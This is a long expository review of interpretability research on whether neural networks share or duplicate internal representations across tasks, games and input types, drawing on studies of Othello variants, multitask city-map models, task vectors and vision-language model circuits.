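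At layer 8, the rotation worked for the first prediction but became less accurate as the game went on. Chawla and colleagues point out that no layers remain after layer 8 to continue the computation in Iago's form. They also suggest that the last layer is more specialised, so a rotation fitted to all layers fits it less well. The second explanation seems more direct, since a rotation that matched the final activations exactly would also produce the right moves.

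### The circuit that selects the rules

Many sequences of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The best prediction is then a weighted mixture:

P(move) = Σ_g P(g | moves so far) · P(move | g)

where P(move | g) is 1 divided by the number of legal moves in game g if the move is legal there, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore needs information about both boards and an estimate of how likely each game is.

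The model represents a square differently for the two games mainly when the square's state is likely to differ between them. The chance of such a difference explained only 35% of the variation in how differently the model represented each square at layer 5, but 95% by layer 8. The directions for "empty" were almost identical in the two games, because a square with a piece on it never becomes empty again in either game.

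Up to layer 4, a probe that predicts which game is being played did no better than a baseline that used only the list of moves. From layer 5 onwards, the probe was about 90% accurate. Chawla and colleagues traced this change to three parts of the model.

After layer 3, the signal has only about 19% of the strength it reaches after layer 4. The layer-4 MLP produces this increase by comparing the boards that the two games imply. The MLP's output along the direction that separates a square's two possible states averaged 2.16 on squares where the games disagree and about 0 elsewhere.

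Head 5 in layer 5 then moves this information into a direction that later layers can use. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the head's output with zeros, the signal at layer 5 fell by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in that layer. The layer-5 MLP is the last part of the circuit, and zeroing it reduced the signal by 1.16. Zeroing the layer-4 MLP had the largest effect, a drop of 3.97, partly because it left head 5 with little information to move.

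To test whether this circuit selects the rules, they used openings that were still legal in both games. For each part of the circuit, they found the direction that separates Classic from NoMidFlip on one set of openings, and added it to the activations on another set. They then measured how much of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games went to moves legal in Classic. This share was 0.48 without steering, rose to 0.68 when they steered towards Classic, and fell to 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Steering head 5 alone had a weaker effect, and steering the runner-up head had none.

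The circuit matters for only a minority of predictions, because the two games usually allow the same moves. When the researchers ablated it, the probability on legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. The circuit acts in the fourth and fifth layers, just before the layers where Singh and colleagues found most of the legal-move detectors, which fits their account.

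### When the rules differ greatly

Classic and DelFlank also have some sequences in common, but here the model does not keep both boards available, because those sequences rarely come from DelFlank. In random play, the probability of a particular sequence is the product of 1 / (number of legal moves) at each turn. DelFlank generally allows more moves, so any one sequence is less likely. For example, if Classic allowed 8 moves per turn and DelFlank allowed 24, each move legal in both games would triple the odds of Classic over DelFlank. After ten such moves, the odds would be 59,049 to 1.

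Chawla and colleagues estimate that, of 20 million DelFlank games, about 19,500 are still legal in Classic at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one or so after move 12. A longer sequence that is legal in both games is almost certainly a Classic game, so tracking the DelFlank board as well would barely improve the model's predictions in training. On such sequences, the layer 5 probes were about 67% accurate for the DelFlank board and about 99% for the Classic board.

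With this pair, the model also selects a game at an earlier layer. Steering at layer 5 had essentially no effect, but steering at layers 2 and 3 moved the predictions towards DelFlank's legal moves, producing about 75% of the largest possible improvement early in the game and about 30% by move 30. Steering at layer 2 also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probes at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%. Steering apparently has to happen before the model has computed the Classic board.

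The cause seems to be that the games rarely produce the same sequences, more than that their rules differ. If two very different games often produced the same sequences, the model would presumably still benefit from tracking both boards.

### Rotated copies and shared weights

The Iago result shows that raw cosine similarity, which Howe and Wingate used to compare their copies of English, can completely miss a rotated copy. But the extra loss and slower learning they found don't depend on any similarity measure.

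Finding that one representation is a rotated copy of another also does not show that the model saved any weights or data. Representations in separately trained models, which share no weights, often match after a rotation too. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) reported this for language models trained on different languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) tested it more thoroughly, using activations from models that had each learned a single language to match sentences with their translations. Without a rotation, 0.2% of sentences were matched correctly, compared with 88.7% with one.

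The rotated activations also worked inside the other model. For example, Zhou and colleagues put the English model's rotated activation for one country in place of another country's name in the German model. The German model then gave a higher probability to the first country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself. Across five languages, the range was 66% to 85%. This resembles the test with Iago, although these models had shared no training.

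Even models trained on the same data can differ by a rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared copies of the same transformer that started from different random weights, and found that the rotations between them were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. For Othello, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained models with different designs and aligned their final layers using an iterative version of Procrustes. Across the seven pairs they tried, average cosine similarity ranged from 74.2% to 93.1% on computer-generated games, where GPT-2 and BART were the most alike, and from 69.2% to 90.3% on games from real players. Two separate Othello networks inside one transformer could therefore produce results much like those Chawla and colleagues found for Classic and Iago.

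The Iago result also suggests some duplication, because neurons respond to weighted sums of the residual stream. If the directions for "C3 is mine" are nearly at right angles in Classic and Iago, a neuron that detects only the Classic direction will hardly respond to the Iago one. The model must either use different neurons for the two games or give the same neurons extra weights so that they respond to both directions. Chawla and colleagues did not ablate neurons to find out which. Classic and NoMidFlip give much better evidence that the model avoids duplication, because their directions match without a rotation, so the same neurons can read both boards with the same weights.

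The two sets of findings may therefore be compatible. A transformer could learn the same structure twice, in two orientations, and use data and capacity on both. Neither group tested this inference directly. One test would be to train on fewer Iago games and see whether the Classic games make up for the missing ones. Another would be to shrink the model until it has too little capacity for two boards.

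### Earlier work with shared tokens

An earlier experiment also shows how much shared tokens matter. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) kept the rules of Othello fixed and wrote the games in several artificial languages. In the simplest version, each language had its own token for every square. They trained a probe on one language and used it to read the board from games in another. The probe classified 53% of squares correctly when the languages shared no tokens, 82% when they shared one, and 97% when they shared two. Schäfer and colleagues similarly found that sharing a small part of the vocabulary between their copies of English noticeably improved the model's predictions.

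Hua and colleagues called these shared tokens "anchor tokens" and concluded that, without them, the model does not reliably learn one representation shared by all its languages. But they applied the probes without a rotation, so a rotated copy of the board representation would have looked unaligned. The representations for Classic and Iago would probably have failed the same test.

They also found that learning in one language may not transfer to the other, even when the model's internal boards for the two match closely. They first trained models on games that all began with the same three moves, which left room for improvement, and then trained them further on more varied games in only one language. Even when eight anchor tokens had aligned the two languages well, this further training worsened predictions in the other language. Learning did transfer when the model read games in either language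 but predicted moves in one common set of output tokens.

### How far the results extend

Chawla and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, but chance may affect which datasets a model aligns. When Hua and colleagues trained a model on 20 languages, the languages formed clusters, with good alignment within each cluster and poor alignment between clusters. Hua and colleagues could not control which languages clustered together.

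All the mixed models in *MetaOthello* also had the same architecture and size, and each was trained on equal numbers of games from just two variants. An uneven mixture might produce a different result, as it did with copies of English. Adding more games might bring the representations closer together, as predicted by the hypothesis that more tasks drive convergence. The three-part circuit comes from only one of the four mixed models, and the DelFlank results show that a model trained on another pair of games can work differently.

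## Seven tasks about one map of cities

Chawla and colleagues trained each mixed model on just two games. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on up to seven tasks about one map of cities, then added new cities to the map. Joint training gave the models a common representation of the cities. But a model that learned about new cities through one task could not always use them in the others.

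### Learning a map from answers

The map has 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, placed on a flat plane by longitude and latitude. Each city's name is a random number between 0 and 9999, unrelated to its location. The models train on lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", where 769 is the distance between the two cities in tenths of a degree. Each character is a separate token, and the lines contain no coordinates.

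| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Number |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Number |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | 0 to 180 degrees |
| Compass | In which direction does one city lie from another? | One of eight directions |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline around several others? | True or false |
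| Perimeter | How long is the boundary of a shape with cities at its corners? | Number |
| Crossing | Does the line between two cities cross the line between two others? | True or false |

For six of the seven tasks, a model trained on that task alone learned it. A linear probe could read the cities' coordinates from the activations of each of these models, so they had learned a map from the answers alone. But they arranged the cities very differently, in long threads for distance, a sheet for angle and separate clusters for compass. The similarity between single-task models' representations, measured by CKA, was as low as 0.48.

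The distance models resembled the others least. This is surprising because a perimeter is a sum of distances, yet the perimeter models were not outliers. Park has not determined why.

The seventh task, crossing, failed on its own. Accuracy stayed near chance and no map appeared in the activations.

### What joint training changes

Park then trained models on pairs of tasks. CKA between any two of these models was above 0.84, and averaged about 0.85 for models with no task in common. For example, a model trained on distance and angle arranged the cities much like one trained on compass and perimeter. Training on a third task raised the similarity further in layer 3 but not in layers 4 to 6. Noise would score about 0.05 with roughly 4,500 cities and 256 numbers for each, so the measure alone does not explain the high scores.

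This is some of the best controlled evidence for the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, although it comes from a single architecture. Every model was trained on 42 million examples, so longer training can't explain the result. But each task has its own million distinct examples, so the two-task models were also trained on twice as many different questions, which could explain some of the convergence.

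These comparisons are all between separate models, but Park also did a smaller check within one model. Each line starts with the name of the task, so a model could represent a city one way for distance and another way for compass. Park found that changing the task name made a negligible difference to a city's representation. The city models used one encoding even though they could tell their tasks apart from the start, unlike the Othello models, which could not tell their games apart at first.

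Joint training also made the crossing task learnable, whichever of the other six tasks it was paired with. Park suggests that the other task leads the model to build a map, which it can then use for crossing. True-or-false answers can't fully explain why crossing is hard to learn alone, since the inside task has them too and trains well alone. A model trained on all seven tasks learned them all. Its map was visible without a probe, in a plot of the directions along which the activations varied most.

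### Shared data and shared tasks

Models could develop similar representations because they train on the same data or because they learn the same tasks. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tried to separate these causes by training pairs of models and measuring CKA between them.

When both models were trained on the same categories, their similarity generally rose with the proportion of examples they shared, in both image classifiers and small language models. Similarity also usually rose when the models had more tasks in common, meaning that more categories or collections of text appeared in both training sets, but the amount of shared data rose too.

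Li and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which every image has a shape, a digit and a colour. Both models trained on the same images, and only the labels differed. At the lowest overlap in labels, one model learned to identify the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two properties, one of them shared. At the highest, both learned all three. Similarity between the models rose with the overlap in labels.

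They compared the two causes using mutual information, which measures how well one quantity predicts another. The mutual information between overlap and CKA was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures measure how closely similarity follows the overlap, not how much it rises. They come from different datasets, and the task-only figure comes from one type of image classifier, which is not a transformer. The labels also became much finer as the overlap grew, from 8 or 10 categories to 800, so harder tasks may have contributed to the similarity.

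There was one clear exception. On two of the image datasets, models with fewer categories in common represented familiar kinds of images more similarly.

Park's models became similar without sharing any task, but all seven tasks depend on the same coordinates. The shape and digit in Li and colleagues' images are unrelated, so representing one does little to help a model learn the other. A shared representation seems to depend on whether the tasks require the same underlying information, regardless of how the questions look.

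### Adding a hundred cities

If all of a model's tasks use one map, a city added through one task should be available to the others. To test this, Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis. Park then trained the seven-task model on 100,000 questions from a single task, each involving at least one Atlantis city. The training data also included 20,000 of the original questions, to prevent forgetting, and 256 questions without Atlantis from each task.

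Park scored how well the model could then use Atlantis in every task. For tasks with numerical answers, apart from small technicalities, the score is

log(error before / error after) / log(error before / error on ordinary cities)

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the model handles Atlantis as well as it handles other cities. If the error on Atlantis falls from 1,000 to 100, and the error on other cities is 10, the score is 0.5.

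Training on angle questions improved the model's answers about Atlantis in all the tasks, while training on distance questions helped only with distance. In general, training on one task helped more with another if models trained on each task alone had similar representations. Park finds this puzzling, because the model being tested had learned all seven tasks together and seemed to use one map for them.

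Adding distance questions to another task did active harm. Park fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do as well as the better of its two members:

improvement(j and k) = max(improvement(j), improvement(k))

Pairs that included distance often fell short of this. A probe trained on 4,000 ordinary cities also made errors nearly ten times larger in locating Atlantis when the pair included distance than when it did not.

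When Atlantis was part of the original training data, the probe located it as accurately as any other place, so cities in the middle of an ocean are not inherently difficult. The distance task did the same harm in a model with about four times as many parameters, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause.

### Sharing in use and sharing in learning

Park explains these results by distinguishing the forward pass, in which a model computes an answer, from the backward pass, in which the training algorithm calculates how to change each weight. The tasks can share a map in the forward pass without sharing what they learn in the backward pass. On this account, training on distance questions stores Atlantis outside the common map, in directions that other tasks don't use.

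Similarly, in Hua and colleagues' Othello models, what a model later learned in one language did not always transfer to another, even when the two were well aligned. A shared representation is therefore weaker evidence of future transfer than it first appears, because new training may bypass it, even though it combines what the model has already learned.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Park stresses. Nobody has shown that making the distance representation more like the others would improve transfer. Distance is also the only task in the experiment that Park calls "divergent", meaning that its single-task models resemble the others least, so something else about distance could be responsible. Park infers the separate storage from the failed probe and the poor transfer, without finding the directions and ablating them.

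### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, did find and suppress separate directions in transformers that handle new tasks without changing their weights. In the simplest experiment, the model reads a series of rolls of a biased die and predicts the next one. Each die has its own probabilities and counts as a separate task. Three major dice supplied 90% of the training data, and a varying number of minor dice supplied the rest.

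A model can predict the rolls by working out which of the dice it was trained on is most likely and recalling that die's probabilities, or by counting how often each number has come up so far. Recall works well with few rolls but only for dice seen in training, while counting works for any die.

To see how the model recalls a die, Yan and colleagues computed a task vector for each one, which is the average activation after many rolls of that die, minus the average for all dice. With three dice, the activation was approximately

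h ≈ average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + (a vector for the latest roll)

where θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the task vectors and the weights β add up to 1. The weights closely followed the correct probability of each die given the rolls so far. The activation therefore starts near the middle of a triangle and moves towards one corner as evidence builds up.

This triangle cannot represent every possible die, because it lies in a two-dimensional plane and the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five dimensions. Yan and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If unfamiliar tasks vary in many more dimensions than the task vectors span, an accurate model whose predictions change smoothly with its activations must represent those tasks partly outside the task vectors' subspace.

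The trained models went further than the proof requires. With few minor tasks, activations for unfamiliar dice stayed largely within the plane. With many, they moved to a subspace nearly at right angles to it. Two random subspaces in a large space are also nearly orthogonal, so the angle alone is weak evidence. Yan and colleagues therefore suppressed each subspace in turn. They did the same in models trained on Markov chains, where each token depends on the one before, and on linear regression, where the model infers a formula from examples. The table gives the share of the benefit from earlier tokens that the model lost:

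| Data | Familiar tasks, task-vector subspace suppressed | Unfamiliar tasks, task-vector subspace suppressed | Familiar tasks, second subspace suppressed | Unfamiliar tasks, second subspace suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

A loss above 100% means the model did worse than if it had learned nothing from the earlier tokens. For the second subspace, the researchers subtracted more than the whole signal, which reversed it instead of just deleting it. The selectivity of the damage is therefore more informative than its size. Suppressing random directions in the same way caused a loss of only 2% to 3% on unfamiliar tasks.

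This is strong evidence that one transformer can keep two methods in separate directions, though not necessarily in separate neurons. All the unfamiliar tasks share a single subspace, so the methods are not divided by dataset.

The models appear to switch to a shared, general method because they have too few examples to learn each task separately. The minor tasks together always made up 10% of the training data, so adding more tasks left less data for each. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per task fixed, the models no longer switched within the range tested. Widening the model from 32 to 512 dimensions only delayed the switch. Schäfer and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that limited capacity forces copies of English to share.

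Yan and colleagues also saw a similar separation between familiar and unnatural versions of word tasks, such as translation and finding antonyms, in all but one of the 12 pretrained language models they examined. They did not test this separation by suppressing directions.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", even in models that perform well. A representation is fractured if the model encodes one principle several times in unconnected ways, and entangled if it mixes things that should be independent. A model that counted bricks and apples with separate mechanisms would have a fractured representation of counting. If the type of object also interfered with the count, the representation would be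 entangled as well. Fracture is close to what Howe and Wingate call compartmentalisation.

The main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's position and giving its colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred such networks by choosing which pictures would produce the next generation, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the usual training method. The two pictures are almost identical.

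The networks are very different inside. Each neuron's activity over all the pixels forms a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are mostly symmetrical, and some correspond to parts of the face. In the trained network, they are an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing certain single weights in the bred network opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink, but changing single weights in the trained network just distorts the skull.

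A rotation might reveal hidden order in the trained network, as it did for the scrambled version of Othello. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by looking at the main directions of variation in the activations and by changing the weights in random directions, but the difference between the networks remained.

They attribute it partly to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical before they looked like a face, so later features could build on that symmetry. But a language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop separate arithmetic rules for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to reuse. The copies of English fit this idea, since they shared more when one was much more common than the other.

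But training a network to draw one skull does little to encourage it to learn symmetry. The network can reach a perfect score without it, and there is no second skull on which the rule would help. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the representation or might only produce more fragments, and they leave the experiment to others. Their networks were also simple feedforward networks without attention.

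Most of Kumar and colleagues' own evidence about large language models is behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign of separate methods of counting. A single shared method could also fail in this way if the animal words disrupted its input. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake, but we can't tell from its correct answers whether it counts everything with one method or has learned enough separate ones.

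Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, gives a more general reason to expect fragments. Deep networks can fit the same data in many ways, training usually finds a patchwork first, and there is little pressure to unify it once the predictions are good enough. Park's results suggest that a second task that needs the same information can create such pressure.

Another approach is to reward regular representations directly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when the compression failed. The first network was a small transformer learning division modulo 97. Such models often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the extra penalty, the transformer learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth as many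 steps as with weight decay alone. This links more regular representations to faster generalisation in a transformer, although the penalty could also help by discouraging memorisation in general.

The entangled half of the hypothesis has less support in transformers. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes into single tokens, so a token's number did not reveal its five parts. Representing every joint combination would take 242 dimensions, but tracking the processes separately takes only 10. The transformer ended up using about 10, with each process in its own orthogonal subspace. When the processes were not fully independent, models still separated them early in training, even though this made their predictions worse.

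Fracturing does appear in large image models. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, studied 46 of them, including transformers and older designs. They tested, for instance, whether the change from two to three has the same direction in activation space for dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres. Across ten such concepts, they found a consistent direction within 99.1% of the groups of images, but that direction carried over to another group in only 52.2% of cases. The direction for the change from dog to horse, where photographs and sketches show the same shapes, nearly always carried over.

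The direction from two to three failed to carry over in 8 of 12 cases in a transformer trained to classify labelled images, but it carried over in all 12 in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Captions may explain the difference, since the word "three" can describe all four kinds of picture, but the models also differ in size and training data. Sonthalia and colleagues examined only the final activations, so a model could still share earlier steps of the computation across kinds of picture, or reach a common direction through separate computations.

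## Pictures and text in vision-language models

Vision-language models accept both images and text, which differ more than the kinds of picture Sonthalia and colleagues compared. A photograph of three bananas, for example, looks nothing like the word "banana" written three times. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three of these models the same tasks as images and as text, and located the circuit for each form. The circuits had few components in common, yet large parts of them were interchangeable.

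### How an image becomes tokens

A typical vision-language model connects a pretrained image encoder, which turns images into vectors, to a language model called the decoder. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the encoder divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid of patches and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to produce a 16 × 16 grid, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, and uses a learned matrix to map each remaining vector into the decoder's residual stream. This produces 256 image tokens, each covering about 56 × 56 pixels.

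The decoder receives the image tokens and the words of the prompt in one sequence, and can use all its heads and neurons on both. The encoder processes only images, so the design imposes some separation between images and text. Nikankin and colleagues studied the decoder, where any separation has to come from training.

### Five tasks in two forms

The table shows each model's accuracy with text, followed by its accuracy with pictures:

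| Task | Text or picture | Qwen2-VL 7B | Pixtral 12B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of objects, or an image of them | 79% / 71% | 49% / 66% | 89% / 73% |
| Arithmetic | A typed calculation, or an image of one | 99% / 68% | 26% / 23% | 99% / 88% |
| Colour ordering | A described row of coloured objects, or an image of one | 87% / 74% | 77% / 81% | 76% / 46% |
| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark, or a photograph | 74% / 68% | 83% / 45% | 81% / 67% |
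| Sentiment | A description of a scene, or an image of it | 97% / 93% | 98% / 70% | 99% / 93% |

The models did better with text than with pictures in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Even in arithmetic, where the image shows only the calculation in large black type, Qwen2-VL's accuracy was almost a third lower with images than with text. The two exceptions were counting and colour ordering in Pixtral. Nikankin and colleagues set out to explain why the models usually do better with text.

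### Comparing the circuits

They counted a component as one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position in the prompt. To rank the components, they used a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the original prompt and an altered one with a different answer. They then kept the smallest set of top-ranked components with a faithfulness above 80%, where

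faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the altered prompt's answer. D_full is the value of D for the intact model, D_circuit is its value when every component outside the circuit gets its activation from the altered prompt, and D_none is its value when every component does. On average, text circuits contained 7% of all components and picture circuits 15%, since a picture takes up more positions.

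Each circuit has three parts. The data part covers the positions of the picture or its replacement text. The question part covers the positions of the question, which is worded nearly the same in both forms. The answer part covers the last position, where the model produces its answer.

For each part, Nikankin and colleagues measured the Jaccard overlap J between the text and picture circuits and corrected it for chance:

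corrected overlap = (J − J_random) / (1 − J_random)

The score is adjusted for J_random, the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes, so 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical circuits. The data parts scored close to zero, the question parts 12% and the answer parts 38%. Overall, the circuits shared 18% of their components on average.

A low score for the data parts is unsurprising, because image tokens and words are very different inputs. The 12% for the question is more surprising, because the model reads almost the same words in both cases.

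These scores may understate the sharing, because the correction doesn't remove the limit that unequal circuit sizes put on J. For counting, Gemma 3's text circuit has 5% of the components and its picture circuit has 20%, so J could not exceed 0.25 even if the picture circuit contained the whole text circuit. This limit probably affects the question and answer parts less, because most of the extra components should be at image positions. Comparing with random circuits also doesn't measure how closely two searches for the same circuit would agree, and Li and Subramani's two attribution methods agreed poorly.

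### Swapping parts between circuits

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether corresponding parts of the two circuits do the same job. For example, they gave the model a text prompt and kept the data and answer parts of the text circuit but replaced its question part with the picture circuit's. All other components got their activations from the altered prompt, as before. They also made the reverse swap on picture prompts and averaged the two faithfulness scores.

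Swapping the question parts or the answer parts had little effect, but swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to the level of randomly chosen components. The researchers scaled the results so that a random part of the same size scored zero. The question and answer swaps therefore didn't succeed simply because those parts are unimportant.

Circuits with different components can do the same thing. Suppose two heads, A and B, both copy the count of bananas to the last position. If A ranks just above the cut-off for text and B just above it for pictures, the circuits will contain different heads. But B can replace A on a text prompt, so the swap succeeds. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as a form of redundancy. It fits the evidence that other parts of a model often compensate when researchers ablate one.

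The picture circuit's question and answer parts also work on text, so they are not a separate subnetwork in the strict sense. Low overlap alone would have suggested that they were separate. The swap test only shows that two parts have the same effect on the answer, though, and they could produce that effect through different steps.

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to two models that accept speech, using short statements in spoken and written form. Again, the question and answer parts were interchangeable, but the data parts were not. The corrected overlap was much higher than for pictures, at 0.54 to 0.68 for the question and 0.66 to 0.89 for the answer. Speech contains the same words as the text, which may explain the difference.

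The data parts hardly overlapped in one of the speech models, Qwen2-Audio. In the other, Ultravox, their overlap scored above 0.40, but they still failed the swap test. The number of components two circuits share, whether high or low, is therefore not a reliable sign of whether they are interchangeable.

### Sharing that comes too late

An attention head can read other positions only as they are represented at its own layer. If the question tokens collect information about the image in the middle layers, they therefore benefit little from later improvements to the image tokens.

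Nikankin and colleagues found signs of this problem. For each image token, they took the highest cosine similarity to any token in the matching text, then averaged these values at each layer. Similarity rose with depth but became high only after information from the image had passed to the question tokens. Gemma 3 was an exception, with high similarity in most layers.

They tried to correct the timing with **back-patching**. They ran the model on a picture and recorded the image tokens' activations at a late layer. Then they ran it again, replaced the image tokens' activations at an earlier layer with the recorded ones, and let the remaining layers run as usual. This gave the early layers image tokens in a form closer to text, without further training.

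Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gain ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 points for sentiment in Pixtral. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points. Nikankin and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each model and task, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

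Back-patching also sends the image tokens through some layers twice, so the extra computation might account for the gain. To check, the researchers back-patched text prompts in the same way, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. But accuracy on text was often already close to 100%, so it had little room to rise. Repeating the back-patching usually lowered accuracy, however, which suggests that more computation does not help in itself.

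Cho and colleagues used back-patching on prompts in which a recording contradicted the text. The share of answers that followed the recording rose from 35% to 46%, where 50% would mean no preference.

The results suggest that it matters where in the model a shared representation appears. If the representations of pictures and text become similar only in the last layers, a similarity score measured there can be high even though the model has done most of its processing on two different encodings. Two thirds of the accuracy gap remained after back-patching, so late alignment probably explains only part of the gap.

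### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model maps different languages and modalities into one space of meanings, rather than keeping a separate subspace for each type of data. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from sight, hearing and the other senses.

Their basic test is whether an input is closer to its counterpart in another form than to an unrelated input:

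sim(image, its caption) > sim(image, another caption)

Here, sim is the cosine similarity between activations at the same layer. For 1,000 images, matching pairs were more similar in the middle layers of two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon. The researchers found the same pattern for sentences and their translations, and for sounds and their labels.

They also used the **logit lens**, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer to see which word they are closest to. When Llama 3 read Chinese, its activations from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. When LLaVA received images of a single colour, the closest word in its vocabulary was the name of that colour up to about 20% of the time.

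To test whether the model uses this common space, Wu and colleagues showed Chameleon images with two colours. They replaced the activations for one colour's patches with the output vector for a new colour's name minus the output vector for the old colour's name. Chameleon then had to name both the new colour and the unchanged one, so repeating the inserted word was not enough. It succeeded in more than 80% of the 48 cases when they intervened at the best layer. English words could also steer the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text and change how Llama 2 completed a line of Python.

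This is good evidence that words and images share some directions in activation space. The similarity test is weaker than it sounds, though, because an image can be closer to its own caption than to other captions even if all images lie far from all captions.

The findings are also compatible with the low overlaps that Nikankin and colleagues found, because different heads and neurons can write to the same directions in the residual stream. This is the reverse of two datasets using the same neurons but different directions. Shared directions could also explain why the question parts are interchangeable. If the data parts for pictures and text write to the same directions, a component that reads those directions can work with either.

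The common space may form only in the model's later layers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The researchers replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, a substitute network that expresses the layer's output as a small number of features that people can label. Features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. In earlier layers, visual and verbal features were mostly separate. For instance, an image of Mars activated visual features for a space shuttle although no text mentioned one.

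Yang and colleagues also suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, and the output changed to match. They relied on human labelling and a few detailed cases, so layer 20 is a rough estimate. It is hard to reconcile with the high similarity that Nikankin and colleagues found through most of the larger Gemma 3. But unlike Wu and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues did not subtract the similarity to unrelated text, so some of the similarity they found may have nothing to do with meaning.

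### When the text comes before the picture

In Nikankin and colleagues' prompts, the picture comes before the question. The decoder processes tokens from left to right, so its representations of the image tokens can't depend on the question. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) put the question first and found that this order changed how the model represented the image.

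One experiment used simple images of coloured shapes and questions such as "How many shapes are red in the image?" From the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL 7B onwards, a linear probe could identify which shapes the question asked about. The probe performed at chance without the question, but this control proves little because nothing else in the prompt identified the relevant shapes.

Steering gave stronger evidence. Song and colleagues averaged the difference between a shape's activations when it was relevant and when it was not. Adding this vector to an irrelevant shape's activations, or subtracting it from a relevant one's, changed the answer as intended in about 60% of counting questions and nearly all questions of the other two types. A vector from one type of question usually worked on the others, and vectors from the simple images also worked on photographs. The model therefore seems to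 attach a general marker to image tokens that means "this is the object in question".

Later layers also strengthened the properties the prompt asked about. A prompt about shape increased the activations along the directions for each object's shape, with little effect on colour, and a prompt about colour did the opposite. When the researchers prevented the relevant object's tokens from changing further, the model became less confident in the right answer. They also found the marker and the strengthening in a second model, InternVL3 8B, although they tested only shape and colour.

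These results complicate the finding that data parts are specific to pictures or text. The model may use different components to process an image and a list, but what those components compute can still depend on language. Repeating the swap test with the question first would show whether that order makes the data parts more alike.

### Training on both from the start

Many vision-language models start from a trained language model, so their circuits for text exist before any training on images. Much of what they share between pictures and text may therefore be inherited from the language model. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL 7B and the text-only Qwen2.5-Math 7B use many of the same neurons on reasoning problems, but these two models come from the same family.

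Qwen2-VL's decoder also started as a text-only model, whereas Gemma 3's decoder was trained on text and images from the beginning. Gemma 3 still had different circuits for the two, so adding vision late can't be the only cause of separation. However, Gemma 3 is not a pure case of joint training because, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers kept the image encoder frozen, so only the decoder could adapt to both kinds of data.

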